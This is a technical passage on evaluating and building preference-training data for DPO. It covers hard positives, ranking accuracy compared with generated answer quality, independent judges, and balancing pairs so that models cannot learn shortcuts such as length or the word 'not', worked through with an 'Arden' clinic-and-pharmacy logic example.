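Testing whether a model rejects every edit requires hard positives, which are edited items that are still correct. A test with only hard negatives can't detect this, however hard they are, because every edited item in it is wrong. Using hard positives, Kamath and colleagues found that fine-tuned CLIP models often ranked harmless rewordings below false captions. The hard positives and hard negatives should come from the same source and have edits of similar size. If people write the hard positives and a language model writes the hard negatives, the model under test can tell them apart by style.

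A generator may give a hard positive a low probability simply because it gives another good wording a higher one, so the change in probability during training is more informative than the probability itself. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a hard positive and a hard negative both start with a log-probability of −12. If they end at −13 and −18, training has mostly penalized the error. If both end at −18, it has penalized the change of wording. This test misses any rewording that nobody thought to include, and it depends on the hard positives being correct.

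### Ranking pairs and writing answers

These comparisons all use texts supplied to the model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) examined how well such comparisons predict what a model writes. It defines ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen output at least as much probability as the rejected one. A positive DPO margin is a different test, because the margin measures only how the relative probability of the two outputs has changed since training began.

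Four widely used chat models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in only 40% to 42% of pairs from one dataset. This is partly because preferred answers are often longer, and longer answers have lower probabilities. Correcting for length raised the figures to 53% to 54%, still close to chance. Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect training would typically have given over 90% without the length correction.

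The reference model is a large part of the reason. Let $c$ be the log of how many times more likely the rejected output is than the chosen one under the reference model. Chen and colleagues show that the trained model ranks the pair correctly exactly when

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c).$$

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. The Arden pair in the earlier table of log-probabilities has $c = 0.3$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ its ranking flips once the loss falls to 0.678. For two long answers with $c = 50$, the loss must first fall to 0.007. This suggests that near misses are much easier to re-rank than long answers with different wording. The pairs that Chen and colleagues found hard to learn were indeed much longer than the easy ones.

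They also trained three models on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. When validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly, even though these pairs were in the training data.

To compare ranking with writing, Chen and colleagues had one of their models, Pythia-2.8B, answer 500 prompts at several stages of training, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. Early on, ranking accuracy and answer quality improved together. As the model moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising and test loss kept falling, but the answers got worse. They suspect that widening the margin too far damages general writing ability. The experiment used a single dataset and prompts from the training set, so the turning point could differ in other settings.

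Later results also show that a model's ranking and writing don't always improve together. In the CLAIR experiments, the trained model's benchmark score improved, although it still gave the rejected answers more probability overall. Curci and colleagues' models got better at separating chosen from rejected outputs when each side came from a single source, but their benchmark scores hardly improved.

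Free generation is therefore the most direct test of what training was supposed to change, but it can easily miss rare errors. If a model makes a certain mistake once in 200 answers, a sample of 100 has about a 61% chance of containing none. Free generation also doesn't show why a model improved, since a model that has learned the "not" shortcut will write perfect conclusions as long as every test prompt calls for a "not".

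### Judges that did not build the data

A test's result can depend on which judge marks the answers. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, studied models that solve competition mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. The models often found the right answer by running code and skipped the reasoning that would justify it. The researchers used DPO to train GPT-4.1 to reason more fully.

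Among solutions with correct final answers, GPT-5 preferred the trained model's to the original's in 58.2% of comparisons, and the share of the reference solution's steps that the model left out fell from 49.9% to 46.6%. But a separate checker, a Qwen model trained on about 800,000 annotated steps, gave the trained model a lower score for step-by-step correctness than the original (83.3% against 85.9%). Neither judge's results are conclusive, because GPT-5 had also selected the problems and the step checker can miss an omitted derivation if every written step is sound. The share of problems solved rose from 27.0% to 27.6%.

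An, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Hierarchical Sequences*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to compare two satellite images, then describe and map what had changed. Google's Gemini wrote the example descriptions. GPT-5.5 accepted 78.6% of the trained model's descriptions, compared with 47.8% of the original model's. GPT-5.5 judged them against reference descriptions, so a model that had picked up the references' style might have had an advantage. Two people who saw only the images and the model's output accepted 73.5% of the trained model's descriptions and 42.3% of the original's, which makes it unlikely that style explains most of the gain. These raters weren't fully independent, though, because they were among four students who had checked the example descriptions.

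A judge that is independent of the data can still make the same mistakes as whoever labelled it. Two language models may both prefer long answers, and people may miss a subtle error that the original labeller also missed.

### Holding irrelevant features constant

It is better to build pairs with fewer shortcuts. Pooling many sources makes each source's telltale features less consistent, but holding a feature constant within each pair is stricter, because the model then can't use that feature to tell the two examples apart.

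The tool-use pairs do this with the answer. To produce each chosen solution, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to treat code results as hints and derive the solution mathematically. For the rejected one, they had the same model rewrite a passage of the chosen solution to rely on the code's output and omit some of the reasoning. They kept only pairs in which both solutions had the same intermediate results and the same correct final answer. Neither the correctness of the answer nor the source model can therefore predict which solution is the chosen one.

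However, the prompt for the rewrites contains suggested stock phrases, such as "the computation suggests…", and an instruction to include fewer derivations. The rejected solutions may therefore be recognizable by those phrases or by their length, and a model could learn to avoid the phrases without reasoning better. The smaller share of missing steps, as judged by GPT-5, suggests that the model learned more than that. The experiments don't include training without the equal-answer rule, so they can't show how much the rule contributed.

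An and colleagues asked Gemini to rewrite each correct description with one or two false facts, such as a new building in the wrong part of the image. The rewrite had to be 0.8 to 1.2 times as long as the original and keep the same order of points. It also couldn't contain words such as "mask" or "ground truth", because Gemini's input included a map of the true changes, called a mask, and any reference to it would have marked the text as Gemini's. The correct descriptions couldn't contain "mask" either.

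These limits are instructions in a prompt, and An and colleagues don't report how often Gemini followed them. Even if it always did, every negative could be 1.1 times as long as its positive, which is within the limit but would let a model identify the negative in every pair by length alone. To balance length, the negatives should be longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half.

The reward model was trained on the negatives and then supplied a small part of the reward for training the generator. When a correct description was paired with its false version, Gemini had written both, so the reward model couldn't use Gemini's style to tell them apart. But other pairs ranked even the generator's worst attempt above Gemini's negative. The texts in these pairs again differ in source, and the ranking may be wrong when the attempt has more errors than the negative. Leaving out the reward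 model lowered an automatic score for the descriptions from 71.3 to 69.7. No experiment removed only the length and wording limits, so their effect is unknown.

### Balancing the Arden data

In the simplest Arden pairs, the chosen conclusion always contains "not" and the rejected one never does. The way to balance them is to add prompts for which the same two conclusions swap places. Half the pairs could have these premises:

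- Every clinic in the region has a pharmacy. Arden has no pharmacy.

The chosen output is "Arden is not a clinic in the region", and the rejected one is "Arden is a clinic in the region". The other half could have these:

- Every place in the region with a pharmacy is a clinic. Arden is in the region and has a pharmacy.

Now "Arden is a clinic in the region" is the chosen output and "Arden is not a clinic in the region" the rejected one. Across the dataset, 50% of chosen and 50% of rejected conclusions contain "not", so the formula for a single feature gives

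$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|0.5 - 0.5| = 50\%.$$

When the same two sentences swap roles, each is chosen as often as it is rejected, so no classifier that sees only the conclusions can do better than chance. Balancing only the word "not" does not guarantee this. If the second half used conclusions about pharmacies, with "Arden has a pharmacy" chosen over "Arden does not have a pharmacy", "not" would still be balanced, but a classifier could get every pair right by choosing the sentence with "not" for clinics and the one without it for pharmacies.

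Even with the swapped pairs, a model that reads the premises can get every pair right by choosing a conclusion with a negation only when the premises contain one. In the first half, the premises contain a negation ("no pharmacy") and so does the right conclusion, while in the second half neither does. Two more kinds of prompt break this link.

| Premises | Negation in the premises | Right conclusion |
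|---|---|---|
| Every clinic in the region has a pharmacy. Arden has no pharmacy. | Yes | Not a clinic in the region |
| Every place in the region with a pharmacy is a clinic. Arden is in the region and has a pharmacy. | No | A clinic in the region |
| Every place in the region without a pharmacy is a clinic. Arden is in the region and has no pharmacy. | Yes | A clinic in the region |
| Every clinic in the region is closed on Sundays. Arden is open on Sundays. | No | Not a clinic in the region |

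With equal numbers of all four prompts, copying the negation is right only half the time. For the last row, a reasoner would also need the rule that nothing is both open and closed on Sundays. The model could still use another shortcut, because the right conclusion always contains "not" when the premises begin with "Every clinic" and never does when they begin with "Every place". Rewording the rules would remove that cue, but a builder can only balance features someone has noticed. None of the four prompts includes a negative like "Arden is not a clinic", which is wrong because the premises don't determine whether it's true, so the model could also learn to judge conclusions without learning to recognize undetermined ones.

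Balancing the pairs may also make training harder, because half of them raise the probability of "not" where the other half lower it, and such conflicts can cause likelihood displacement. A CHES filter would probably discard these pairs, while adding a supervised loss term for the chosen outputs would keep them in the training data.
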